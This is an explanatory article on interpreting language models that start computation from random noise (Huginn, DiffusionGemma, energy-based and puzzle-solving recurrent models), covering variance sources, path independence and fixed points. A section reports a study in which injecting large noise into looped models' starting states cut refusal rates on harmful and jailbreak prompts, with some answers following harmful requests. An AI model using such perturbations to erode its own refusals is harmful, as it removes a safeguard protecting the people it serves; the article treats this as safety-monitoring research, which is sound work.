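# Interpreting models whose internal computation starts from random noise

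## Where the noise enters and what can vary between runs

Most language models produce the same activations (the numbers computed by their layers) each time they run on the same prompt, apart from small rounding differences. Their answers can still vary because the software picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from the probabilities the model outputs. Some models, called *noise-started*, also have randomness inside the computation. They start from a random internal state or a random draft of the text and refine it over many steps. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, developed mostly through work on models that are not noise-started.

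*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Before Huginn starts, it fills its internal state with random numbers, 5,280 of them for each token of the prompt. A *noise draw* is one sample of the random numbers used when a trained model runs. If someone gives Huginn the prompt "The capital of France is" twice, on the same weights and the same machine, and takes the single most likely next token each time, both runs may well end in "Paris", but they start from different noise draws. Two random vectors of 5,280 numbers are almost at right angles (their cosine similarity is typically around 0.014 in size), so the two initial states have nothing in common except their scale.

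If a researcher studies one of those runs and finds a few components that seem to look up the capital, that mechanism may be a property of the model or only of that run. The same problem affects audits. The finding "this model has no feature for deception" is a claim about the weights, so for a noise-started model, someone has to show that it also holds for noise draws nobody examined.

### Features, circuits and the tools that find them

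A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that represents something recognisable, such as a direction along which activations are large whenever the text is about France. A *circuit* is a set of model components and connections that together produce a behaviour. In the running example, one component might carry "France" to the end of the prompt and a later layer might turn it into "Paris".

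A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to approximate activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Given an activation a, it finds coefficients z, nearly all zero, such that a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one feature in the dictionary. On the last token of the prompt, perhaps forty of the fifty thousand coefficients are non-zero, and one of them is for the France feature.

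*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. If patching an activation from "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation contained information about the country. The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state, which gives a list of likely tokens before the computation finishes. For example, "Lyon" might be the top token after four repeated steps and "Paris" after sixteen.

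Interpretability tools are usually designed for models in which "the activation at layer 12 on this prompt" refers to a single vector. In a model that starts from random noise, the same phrase refers to a probability distribution over vectors, and applying a tool once examines only one sample from it. Patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, has an additional problem because the copied activation carries the first run's noise along with the information being studied.

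### How each family starts

A *recurrent-depth model* applies the same block of layers many times to an internal state before producing a token. Huginn has a few input layers P (the prelude), a repeated block R and a few output layers C (the coda). For a token sequence x and r repeats, its computation is:

e = P(x)
s₀ ~ N(0, σ²I)
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r
p = C(sᵣ)

The prelude turns the prompt into an embedding e. The model then draws the *starting state* s₀ from a normal distribution, whose variance is 2/5 in the released version. The block R updates the state r times, taking e as an input each time, and the coda turns the final state into next-token probabilities p. The released version has two prelude layers, four repeated layers and two coda layers, so 32 repeats amount to 132 layers of computation.

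Noise enters only through the random starting state. The embedding e is the same on every run, so someone who studies only the prelude can ignore the noise. Later states depend on the random draw, at least at first. Geiping and colleagues chose a random start because earlier work had linked it to path independence, meaning that the model reaches the same long-run behaviour for a given input from any starting state. They also tried adding fresh noise on every pass, but it did not help in preliminary experiments.

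A model can loop without starting from noise. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) sort most looped language models into two lineages, one like Huginn and one like Ouro, which starts from the prompt's token embeddings. They trained 730-million-parameter models that differed only in how the state began. Compared with a start from the prelude's output, a random start scored 3.34 points higher on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 1.22 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but more than a point lower on four of the other eight benchmarks. Their random numbers had a variance of 1/1,536, about 600 times smaller than Huginn's. A third design of theirs starts one internal state from the input and a second from noise. Because the label "looped" doesn't specify whether a model starts from noise, anyone interpreting such a model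 has to find the line of code that sets the first state.

*Diffusion language models* generate text by repeatedly revising a whole block of tokens. In training, a fixed procedure corrupts clean text and the network learns to reverse the corruption. Generation starts from fully corrupted text, so the type of corruption used in training determines whether the model starts from masked or random tokens.

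DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, starts from random tokens. In the algorithm that the DiffusionGemma Team (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, set out, the sampler first fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of about 262,000. Two such canvases agree at even one position only about once in a thousand pairs. Each denoising step then goes as follows:

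1. The network takes in the whole canvas and gives every position a probability distribution over tokens.
2. The sampler draws a candidate token for each position from that distribution.
3. It ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain each prediction is, and accepts candidates from the most certain upwards until their summed entropy uses up a budget of 0.1.
4. It throws away the remaining candidates and puts fresh random tokens in their place.

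A run uses random numbers at the start, when it samples candidates, and when it refills rejected positions. Information also passes between steps through *self-conditioning* vectors, which the model computes from its previous predictions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) describes these vectors as starting at zero. They add no noise of their own, but from the first prediction onwards they depend on the noise in the canvas. The number of steps also varies, because the sampler stops once its predictions are confident and no longer change, after about 12 steps on average and 48 at most. When a canvas is finished, its text becomes permanent and the next canvas starts from new random tokens. Later canvases are conditioned on that text, so noise in the first canvas affects the rest of a long answer.

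Another branch of diffusion starts from Gaussian vectors. It represents each token as a vector and, during training, adds Gaussian noise until nothing of the vector is left. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026) traces the approach to Diffusion-LM in 2022. Almost all new work after 2023 used discrete tokens instead. Dieleman speculates that one reason was a 2023 estimate that a continuous model was 64 times less efficient to train than an ordinary one. The approach made a comeback in 2026. For interpretability, these models are closer to Huginn than to DiffusionGemma, because a researcher can move smoothly from one starting state to another, which isn't possible with random tokens.

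Most recent diffusion language models do neither, as *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes. They start from a block in which every position holds the same mask symbol, then fill the masks in. Kuleshov (2026), in *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model*, starts from this simple masked version to explain today's open-source models. Because an all-masked block contains no noise, the first pass through the network is the same on every run. Randomness enters only when the sampler chooses tokens and the order in which to unmask positions. If it always takes the most likely token at the position where the model is most confident, the entire run repeats. When tokens are sampled, a chance choice can matter a great deal, because in the simplest samplers a position stays fixed once it is unmasked, as *RES* (2026) explains. Other samplers allow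 revision. DiffusionGemma, for example, can overwrite any token until its canvas is finished.

An *energy-based model* scores candidate answers or states and searches for one with a low score, called its energy. The Energy-Based Transformers of Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, give each pair of context x and candidate prediction ŷ an energy E(x, ŷ). The search begins with a random guess and moves downhill in steps of size α:

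ŷ₀ ~ N(0, I)
ŷᵢ₊₁ = ŷᵢ − α∇E(x, ŷᵢ)

The initial guess can affect where a search ends. For example, the energy (y² − 1)² is lowest at y = 1 and y = −1. A search that repeatedly updates y to lower this energy reaches 1 if it starts at 0.2 and −1 if it starts at −0.2. Each of these low points is a *fixed point*, a state that the update leaves unchanged, and the starting states that lead to it form its *basin of attraction*. Whether trained models have several basins is an empirical question.

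Gladstone and colleagues add noise at every step during training, but their inference procedure draws random numbers only for the initial guesses. It can draw several guesses, lower the energy of each by gradient descent, and keep the result with the lowest energy. When it does, the user's answer comes from a selected run, so a researcher who studies a single random draw is studying something slightly different from what the user sees.

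### Puzzle solvers that redraw their start, and one that froze it

Much of the work on fixed points concerns small recurrent networks that solve Sudokus and mazes. Not all of these networks start from new random noise on every run.

*C-VOTING* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a solver with about 27 million parameters, among recurrent models with randomised initialisation. But according to its experimental section, HRM draws its starting state at random once and keeps it for all training and inference, so two runs on the same Sudoku begin from the same vector. AKOrN, a solver built from simulated oscillators, and ItrSA++, the paper's own network of about 3 million parameters, draw a new starting state for each run. The models in *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) do too, and the paper uses 512 random starts over 256 hard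 Sudokus to map where their trajectories ended.

According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), HRM sticks to the first fixed point it meets, usually the one closest to its start, and some of those fixed points are wrong answers. Because HRM starts every puzzle from the same frozen vector, this finding does not show how answers would vary across noise draws. Kubo and colleagues built a version with a different start for each input, retrained it, and got limited gains from choosing among several starts. They warn that randomness can destabilise the updates of a network designed around one fixed start. Resampling the start of the original HRM would be a useful stress test, but it would not show how the model normally runs.

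*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) finds that the training loops in the official code for HRM and a related solver, the Tiny Recursive Model, differ from their published descriptions. HRM works through a puzzle in segments. When the code runs, the later segments for a given puzzle behave as though they began from random values. HRM was therefore trained on varied states, even though its first state never changes.

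### Noise-started models in use in late 2026

DiffusionGemma is the clearest case. Google DeepMind released its weights under a permissive licence, so outsiders can set the noise themselves and record everything the model computes. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists speech recognition and drafting radiology reports among the model's early applications. Huginn's weights are also public, but it is a research model.

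The biggest commercial push comes from Inception, a Californian company that sells the Mercury family of diffusion models. It released Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens before a launch discount (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*). The model generates more than 1,000 tokens a second. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that dozens of enterprises use the earlier Mercury 2 in production, including in search, voice and coding products. It is unclear whether Mercury is noise-started in the strict sense. Constantin describes its start as "rough, noisy output", which could mean random tokens or loosely describe masks, and Inception offers the model only through its own interface. Gemini Diffusion, Google DeepMind's earlier text diffusion model, is closed in the same way.

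Energy-based models are also sold commercially. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarizes a podcast interview with an executive of Logical Intelligence, describes the company's Kona platform as giving deterministic outcomes. Such outcomes could come from a frozen starting point, a fixed random seed, or a search that reaches the same result from any starting point. The word "deterministic" does not distinguish these cases, which someone interpreting the model would treat very differently.

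### Five sources of variation

Suppose two analyses of a noise-started model disagree. The starting noise is only one suspect.

| Source | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The initial state or draft | Weights and prompt | Huginn's s₀; DiffusionGemma's first canvas |
| Noise at later steps | Random numbers drawn after the start | Weights, prompt and starting state | The tokens DiffusionGemma puts in rejected positions |
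| Training seed | Initial weights and data order, hence the model itself | Architecture and training data | A second Huginn from the same recipe |
| Tool seed | Random numbers inside the interpretability method | The model and its recorded activations | The initial dictionary of a sparse autoencoder |
| Numerical differences | Rounding, which depends on chip, software and batch size | Weights, prompt and every random number | One canvas on two kinds of graphics card |

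Papers use the word "seed" for several of these. Kubo and colleagues ran one trained ItrSA++ with five inference seeds, which are noise draws, and found that maze accuracy varied by around one percentage point. Huang and colleagues list "multi-seed replications" of their looped language models as future work, where the seeds would be training seeds. One chart in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has the note "averaged over 3 seeds". Those are presumably noise draws, but the note alone isn't enough to confirm it.

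The small spread on mazes suggests that this network's accuracy is stable across draws when it picks its most confident run out of several. It is no evidence that a retrained ItrSA++ would score within a point of the first, or that the internal states agree across draws, since two runs can solve the same maze through different intermediate states. Without repeated training runs from Huang and colleagues, we can't tell whether their difference of 1.22 points on GSM8K comes from the random start or from luck in training.

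A little algebra makes the separation exact. Let m be some measured quantity, say the drop in the probability of "Paris" after a patch. Let θ be the trained weights and ξ the noise draw. The total variance of m splits into two parts:

Var(m) = E_θ[Var_ξ(m | θ)] + Var_θ(E_ξ[m | θ])

The first part of the total spread is the spread across noise draws within a model, averaged over possible trainings. The second is the spread of the model's average from one training to another. A hundred draws on one set of weights estimate the spread within that model very well but give no information about the second part. One draw from each of ten retrained models estimates the total spread but can't separate the two parts.

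Tool seeds are a separate source of variation. Suppose a researcher records Huginn's activations once for each of a million prompts, trains two sparse autoencoders on the recordings with different tool seeds, and gets nearly the same dictionary both times. The dictionary is stable for those recordings, but a feature in it could still track some accident of the starting state, because each prompt contributed only one draw. Conversely, a feature may respond to France on all fifty draws of the starting state, then split into "French cities" and "French politics" when the researcher retrains the autoencoder with another seed.

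Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, which helps with debugging, but it doesn't show whether a result would hold under a different noise draw. Fragile results repeat as exactly as solid ones because the draw is the same. In many scripts, a single integer sets both the noise draw and the tool's seed, so changing it from 0 to 1 alters both at once. Using separate random-number generators for the model and the tool allows each to be varied alone, with almost no extra effort.

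Numerical differences are the easiest source of variation to forget. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. The order of additions varies with the chip and the batch size. An ordinary network passes the resulting error through its layers once, but a recurrent model feeds it back into the same block dozens of times, where it may shrink or grow. In DiffusionGemma, a tiny discrepancy can push one position over the acceptance threshold, and from then on the two runs contain different tokens even though they used the same random numbers. Before attributing a difference between two runs to the noise, a researcher can run the model twice with identical random numbers, ideally on two machines, and measure how much the results differ.

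## Testing whether the starting noise fades

If Huginn's repeated updates erase the starting noise, two runs on the same prompt should end in nearly the same state, so findings about one run's final state should hold for the others. Anyone with the weights can check this by running the model several times on the same prompt and comparing the final states.

### The test in order

1. Fix the prompt, the weights, the machine and the batch size, and always take the most likely next token, so that only the starting state changes.
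2. Draw many starting states, say 50, from the distribution the model normally uses.
3. Run each one to several depths, such as 4, 16, 32 and 64 passes through the repeated block, and save the state at each depth.
4. At each depth, measure the distance between the states of every pair of runs, separately for each token. Fifty runs give 1,225 pairs.
5. Pass the saved states through the output layers and compare the next-token probabilities.
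6. Let each run write its answer and compare the answers.

All three comparisons are worth making because their results can differ. If two states differ only in directions that the output layers ignore, the probabilities match, but a sparse autoencoder trained on the states would still detect the difference. Answers can also match when probabilities don't, since "Paris" can be the most likely answer with a probability of 0.9 or 0.5. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference between states can change the answer.

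Interpreting the distances requires reference points. Two runs with the same prompt and starting noise differ only through rounding, so the distance between them is the smallest to expect. Runs on different prompts give an upper reference. If runs on "The capital of France is" differ from each other half as much as they differ from runs on "The capital of Italy is", the noise makes up a large part of the state.

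In longer answers, once two runs choose different tokens, the distance between their later states reflects the different texts as well as the starting noise. Feeding both runs the same text avoids this. For DiffusionGemma, both runs also have to share the random numbers used after the start, because its sampler keeps adding random tokens. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effects of the starting noise with those of the later noise.

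### Contraction, drift and cycles

Noise fades most simply when every update brings states closer together. Suppose one pass always shrinks the gap between two states to at most a fraction r of its previous size, with r below 1:

|R(e, s) − R(e, s′)| ≤ r |s − s′|

Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*. Applying the inequality t times gives a bound on the gap after t passes:

|sₜ − s′ₜ| ≤ rᵗ |s₀ − s′₀|

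With r = 0.8, at most 41% of the starting gap remains after 4 passes, 2.8% after 16 and 0.08% after 32. If the model stores its states in bfloat16, which can round a number by up to 0.4%, the gap shrinks to about the size of the rounding error by around pass 25, and further passes won't visibly reduce it.

A contraction can't have multiple fixed points like those covered in the next section. An update doesn't move fixed points, so the distance between two of them would stay the same, but a contraction must shrink that distance.

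*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with two rules. The first replaces x with (x + 1)/2, which halves the distance to 1 each time. Starting from 9, it gives 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, and starting from −7, it gives −3, −1, 0 and 0.5. The gap between the two runs falls from 16 to 1 in four steps. The second rule replaces x with x + 1, so runs that start at 0 and 5 stay 5 apart forever. Their values also depend on when the process stops, so running it longer doesn't help.

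Designers can build networks that are guaranteed to contract, but Anil and colleagues studied unrestricted ones because it is unclear whether the guarantee limits what a network can learn. Without that guarantee, r has to be measured. If the average gap shrinks steadily, plotting it on a logarithmic scale against the number of passes gives a straight line, and the slope gives an estimate of r. The estimate applies only to the prompts and starting states tested, and other starts could behave differently.

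States can also keep moving forever and still lose most of their dependence on where they started. A *limit cycle* is a loop of states that a process approaches and then repeats indefinitely. For example, one rule moves the size of x halfway towards 1 and flips its sign. Starting from 3, it gives −2, 1.5, −1.25 and so on, and ends up alternating between 1 and −1. Starting from −3, it ends up alternating between the same two values, but with the opposite sign to the first run at every step. Path independence requires only that the two runs share a long-run pattern, so this difference doesn't violate it.

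A researcher who compares states only at pass 32 could therefore conclude that the noise has survived in full, when it only affects where each run is in the cycle. Comparing each state with the last several states of the other run, and keeping the smallest distance, distinguishes the two cases. The difference in position still matters for interpretation, because a feature active on one side of the cycle will be on in one run at pass 32 and off in another.

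Whether a model's state settles over time is separate from whether different noise draws lead to the same result. A model with two fixed points settles on every run but may end at a different one depending on the draw, while the runs of a model in a limit cycle can share the same pattern without ever settling. Measuring how far the state moves in the last few passes needs only one run, so it can't show whether different draws lead to the same result. One of Anil and colleagues' maze-solving networks was still moving considerably at the end of its computation on ordinary test mazes, with a last-step change of 11.83 against 1.4 for a similar network. It nevertheless reached almost the same state from different starts and solved 99.96% of the mazes.

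### Path independence and the Asymptotic Alignment score

The case for random starts in language models goes back to this 2022 work on improving accuracy on hard problems. Anil and colleagues proposed the *path independence hypothesis*: among models that fit their training data, those that do so in a path-independent way make better use of extra steps at test time. For example, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function can start anywhere, and more steps bring it closer to the bottom. By contrast, a weather simulation depends on its starting conditions, and running it for longer doesn't improve its forecast for a given day.

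They tested this by training small networks on easy problems and then giving them harder ones. In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They trained it on 32-bit strings and tested it on strings of up to 128 bits. In the maze task, they trained it on 9 × 9 mazes and tested it on mazes as large as 59 × 59. The other three tasks were recognising heavily blurred digits after training on lightly blurred ones, inverting matrices more sensitive to small errors than those in training, and copying values attached to the edges of graphs larger than those in training.

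To measure path independence they introduced the *Asymptotic Alignment score*. For two inputs, say maze A and maze B, the calculation goes like this:

1. Run the network on each maze from its usual start, often a vector of zeros, until the computation ends. Save both final states.
2. Swap them. Run the network on maze A again, starting from the final state for maze B, and the other way round.
3. For each maze, compute the cosine similarity between its new final state and its original one.
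4. Average the results. In practice a batch contains many inputs rather than two.

The highest possible score is 1. The swapped start is deliberately misleading because it already contains a finished solution to the wrong maze. A network that still reaches its original state has therefore overcome a strong push toward a different one. The test takes only two runs per input.

Anil and colleagues then tested the score by searching for starting states that would make a network fail. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 0.32 solved 87% of mazes from its usual start and none from the starts the search found. A network with a score of 1.00 still solved every maze. Results were similar on the prefix-sum task, where accuracy fell from 67% to zero for a network that scored 0.62 and stayed at 100% for one that scored 0.99. This is good evidence that the score measures what it should, although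 a search like this cannot rule out every bad start.

Across networks that differed in depth, learning rate and solver, those with higher path-independence scores were more accurate, provided they ran for enough steps. Good training might have raised both, so Anil and colleagues next changed path independence directly. They retrained twelve prefix-sum networks, starting half the examples in each batch from zeros and the other half from Gaussian noise. In a separate version, they varied the number of steps at random. Both changes raised the score and the accuracy. A third version added a penalty whenever different random starts led to similar final states, and both measures fell.

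The interventions make a causal link much more plausible, but they don't isolate it, because noise in training can improve a network in other ways and a penalty that competes with the main objective can make it worse. Random starts in training also produced agreement across starts at test time, which is more useful to someone interpreting a model. This happened even in some shallow networks that were far from converging at their training depth and reached agreement only when they ran for longer. On individual problems, too, a prefix-sum network's answer was more likely to be right when it reached similar states from different starts, so agreement could serve as a check without an answer key.

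The score needs some adjustment for a noise-started language model. Huginn never starts from the final state of another prompt, so the main test is whether different noise draws lead to similar final states. Starting from another prompt's final state is a useful extra test. Cosine similarity can also overstate agreement. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length, so a small feature could differ between them. If the states for all prompts share a large common component, even unrelated prompts score highly. For example, if two vectors share a component of length 3 and each has its own component of length 1, perpendicular to the shared one and to the other's, their cosine is 0.9. Reporting the similarity between different prompts alongside the similarity between draws shows how much of the agreement is specific to the prompt.

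### Huginn's own check

Geiping and colleagues tested path independence in Huginn by restarting it from up to five random states and plotting how the state moved. They did this for selected tokens in three conversations: a maths problem about omelettes, a question about Goethe's *Faust*, and a request for help with making a bomb. In their plots, the runs quickly converge to the same kind of behaviour from every starting state.

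The states for many tokens settle at a fixed point, but the state for the "3" in "3 egg omelet" orbits, and the state for "wrong" in the bomb request drifts steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues report the same orbits and drifts whatever the starting noise. A drifting state differs between pass 32 and pass 64, so for such a token the pass at which the state is read may matter more than the noise draw.

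The check covers few cases. If one draw in ten led somewhere else, five draws would miss it 59% of the time. The most detailed plots show only the 40 directions, out of 5,280, along which the states vary most, so noise that remains in the other directions would not appear in them. The check provides plots rather than distances, so nobody can use it to calculate r or tell whether the runs end 1% or 10% apart. The results are encouraging about the overall shape of the computation, but an auditor would need to run the full test to find out whether a particular small feature is stable.

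Convergence speed also varies from token to token. Within single runs, Geiping and colleagues measured how far each state was from the state after 128 passes. Convergence was especially slow for the words "really wronged", which give the motive for the bomb request, and the distance for "school" went up and down instead of falling steadily. An average over all tokens could hide slow or unsteady convergence on the words that a safety auditor cares about.

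### Adding far more noise than usual

Whether the starting noise can fade without the prompt's influence fading too depends on how the prompt enters the loop. Some looped models receive the prompt only through the starting state. If such a model reached the same final state from every start, that final state would not depend on the prompt. If a model receives the prompt again at each pass, its final state can still depend on the prompt after the influence of the starting state has faded.

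Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues compared the two designs under heavy noise in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (October 2026). Five of their eight models carry the prompt only in the state: four versions of Ouro, and LoopUS, a looped conversion of an ordinary language model. The other three, Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae, start from noise and re-read the prompt at every pass. The researchers added a random vector to the starting state and scaled it relative to the state's length, so an amplitude of 4 means noise four times as long as the state. For 100 prompts from each dataset, they generated one answer without added noise and three at each amplitude, always choosing the most likely token.

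The table gives results on the safety prompts, which include harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks. Similarity is the share of words that match between the answers with and without added noise, and identical texts score 1.

| Model | How it gets the prompt | Noise amplitude | Similarity | Refusals without and with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Carried in the state | 2 | 0.16 | 73% → 25% |
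| Ouro-2.6B | Carried in the state | 2 | 0.31 | 66% → 57% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Carried in the state | 4 | 0.00 | 66% → 1% |
| Huginn | Re-read at each pass | 50 | 0.63 | 7% → 7% |
| Rec-OLMo | Re-read at each pass | 50 | 0.77 | 1% → 1% |
| Parcae | Re-read at each pass | 50 | 0.39 | 1% → 1% |

At a noise amplitude of 4, every model that carries the prompt in its state produced garbled text or fluent text about something else, such as Python or an invented chat, because the noise had erased the prompt from the only place that held it. The three models that re-read the prompt largely kept their usual rates of broken text and refusals even at an amplitude of 50, although Parcae's rate of broken answers rose from 52% to 59%.

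These amplitudes have different effects in the two designs, and Huginn's tolerance of an amplitude of 50 is less remarkable than it sounds. In Ouro the starting state is the embedded prompt, so the noise damages the question itself. In Huginn the starting state is already random, so adding noise at that amplitude produces another random vector that is about fifty times too long. Huginn also rescales its state at the end of every pass, so the excess length should disappear almost at once, leaving only the unusual direction.

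Ouro-1.4B refused less often at an amplitude of 2, but few of its answers were harmful. Olszowiec and colleagues read the 73 on-topic answers in which a refusal had disappeared. Only 12 followed the harmful request, which is 4% of all 300 safety answers at that amplitude. In 24, the model answered a harmless misreading of the question, and in 25 it began to reason but never reached an answer. Some reasoning-tuned versions of Ouro refused more often under noise.

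The safety evidence for noise-started models is thinner. Rec-OLMo and Parcae have no safety training and refuse only about 1% of requests, so they had almost no refusals to lose. That leaves Huginn, whose overall refusal rate barely changed even though individual answers did. Across the two largest amplitudes, it lost 14 of its 90 original refusals and gained 15 new ones among the 1,260 answers that had not been refusals. An auditor who reported only the rate would call this stable, but someone studying one of the 14 lost refusals, perhaps to find the circuit behind it, would find that the model no longer refused that request.

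### Robustness to added noise and agreement between ordinary draws

Olszowiec and colleagues fixed the random seed for the runs without added noise, so they compared one ordinary start with several extreme ones but never compared two ordinary starts. A model could pass their test on refusal rates even if different ordinary starts lead it to different states. It could also change its wording under extreme noise but be consistent in normal use.

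Adding noise changed the wording of Huginn's answers, which had a similarity of only 0.63 to the originals. Sampling can't explain this, because the models always chose the most likely token. If 16 passes had erased the added noise completely, the answers would have matched word for word. Huginn's average depth in training was 32 passes, so a deeper run might have removed more of the noise. Answers to factual questions changed less, with a similarity of 0.84 on the trivia set, which suggests that noise has the most influence when a prompt has many good answers. Repeating the runs with a second ordinary seed would show how much of the change remains at the normal noise level, and would require one more answer per prompt.

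Their internal measurements are harder to use. In Huginn, the final difference between the noisy and original states was 93–97% of the difference after the first pass, which would mean that each pass shrinks the gap by only about 0.3%. But they averaged the difference over all the tokens in each answer, and by the later tokens many pairs of runs had diverged into different sentences. Much of the remaining gap may come from the different words, so it matters that both runs are fed the same text.

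Anyone who repeats the experiment will also have to decide which tokens get the noise. The main text describes putting it on only the last prompt token, while the appendix defines it over all prompt tokens. Using only the last token is a milder test, because later tokens can still use the intact internal states of the earlier ones.

### Whether the noise is needed

If a model worked just as well from a fixed start, its designers could remove the problem. The closest test is the matched 730-million-parameter comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which a random start raised scores by more than a point on two of ten benchmarks and lowered them by more than a point on four. Scores fell by 1.3 points on MMLU (broad knowledge), 1.8 on MATH500 (competition problems), 1.8 on HumanEval+ (programming) and 2.1 on MBPP+ (programming).

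These differences are small in absolute terms. The random start solved three fewer of 164 problems on HumanEval+ and nine fewer of 500 on MATH500. Luck in training could also produce gaps of this size, so the results are best read as showing no consistent gain from random starts. Huang and colleagues conclude that looped language models can do without random starts.

They also point out that they didn't test agreement across several starts, or depths greater than those used in training. Those are the benefits random starts are supposed to bring. A designer who wants a model that keeps improving when run for longer could still have a reason to train with noise, even if benchmark scores at the normal depth don't change.

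A smaller experiment supports starting from something informative. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) describe Attractor Models, in which an ordinary network proposes an initial prediction and a second network refines it until it stops changing. They trained 60-million-parameter versions with three kinds of starting point and measured perplexity (lower is better) and the share of tokens that reached a nearly fixed point within the step limit.

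| Start | Perplexity | Tokens that converged |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 43.87 | 71.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 41.26 | 78.9% |
| The model's own proposal | 34.05 | 99.7% |

Noise did better than zeros, and the proposal did much better than either. When Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad supplied the proposal only at the start rather than at each step, 12.4% of tokens converged. This fits the results with added noise, since a loop seems to need regular access to its input whatever it starts from. Convergence here means that a single run stopped changing, so the percentages don't measure agreement between draws.

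A researcher still can't replace an existing model's random start with zeros and analyze it as usual. Huginn, for example, was trained from random vectors, whose length is practically never zero. Anil and colleagues wanted to start from zeros at test time, so they included zero starts in their noisy training. For a model trained without zero starts, starting from zeros is an artificial case, and the results need to be checked against runs from ordinary random starts.

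### Early passes and other tokens

Even if the full test succeeds and all 50 runs agree closely after 32 passes, they may still differ at earlier passes. With r = 0.8, up to 41% of the starting gap remains after four passes, so a logit lens reading at that depth could show "Lyon" on one draw and "Rome" on another, even though both runs end in "Paris". These differences matter most for circuits, which are claims about how the model reaches its answer.

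Early stopping can let the starting noise affect the final answer. Geiping and colleagues tried a rule that ends the loop once the next-token probabilities barely change from one pass to the next. An easy token may then leave the loop after a few passes, when its state still contains more noise than it would after 32. The number of passes may also depend on the starting noise drawn. The test should therefore use the stopping rule the model uses in practice.

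Huginn also draws a separate random starting state for each token, both in the prompt and in the text it generates. A five-token prompt uses 26,400 random numbers. If a fresh draw changed the chosen token only 1% of the time, independently at each position, 63% of 100-token answers would contain at least one change. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text. Getting the same first token from different draws is therefore weak evidence that the whole paragraph would be the same.

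The random starts of different tokens also interact, because at each pass a token takes in information from the tokens before it. Noise in the early states of "France" can therefore reach the early states of the last word, so redrawing only the last token's start will underestimate the total effect. Redrawing all the starts together measures that total, and redrawing them one token at a time then shows which word the variation comes from.

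## When different noise leads to different answers

If the effect of the starting noise doesn't fade, runs on the same prompt can settle into a few distinct states, each with its own answer. The starting noise then determines which answer a run gives, and an interpretation of one run may not apply to a run that settled into a different state.

### Two valleys

The earlier example of an energy, E(z) = (z² − 1)², shows how this works when the state is a single number. Between its two valleys, at z = 1 and z = −1, the energy rises from 0 to a ridge of height 1 at z = 0. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gives this update:

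z ← z − 0.1 × 4z(z² − 1) = 1.4z − 0.4z³

Two runs that start close together, on opposite sides of the ridge, go as follows:

| Step | Start at 0.1 | Start at −0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |

The average of the two runs is 0 at every step, but neither run is ever at 0, where the energy is higher than at any point either run passes through. Someone who averaged the runs before interpreting them would wrongly conclude that the state never moves. Averaging a thousand runs, half from each side, would give the same wrong result and make it look more precise.

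Each step multiplies the gap between two states by about 1.4 near the ridge and by about 0.2 near the bottom of a valley. The update therefore contracts within each valley but not across the ridge. Starting points of 0.1 and −0.1 end up 2 apart, while starting points of 0.1 and 0.3 end up together.

How often each answer occurs depends on the energy, where the runs start, and the step size. If the starts come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the steps are very small, 69% of runs end at 1, even though the valleys are equally deep. A run that starts at z = 2 with a step size of 0.1 jumps over the ridge to −0.4 and ends at −1, but with a step size of 0.01 it ends at 1. Changing a model's noise scale or step size for convenience can therefore change how often it gives each answer.

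### Rival fixed points in a Sudoku solver

The clearest picture of competing fixed points in a trained network comes from Ren and Liu's *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, which studies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). HRM starts from a frozen initial state and updates it in up to 16 segments. They recorded the state after each segment and plotted it along the two directions in which the states varied most.

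Ren and Liu saw four patterns. Some runs reached the solution almost at once. Others stayed around one wrong state for many segments, then jumped to the solution. Some failed runs wandered without settling, and others settled at what they call a spurious fixed point, where the decoded board was wrong.

For a puzzle that HRM solved only after a delay, they located both the correct and the spurious fixed point, then ran the model from many starting states across the plot. A clear boundary separated the two basins. The model reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the correct fixed point, but when it started closer to the spurious one, it stayed stuck for a long and variable number of segments, sometimes forever.

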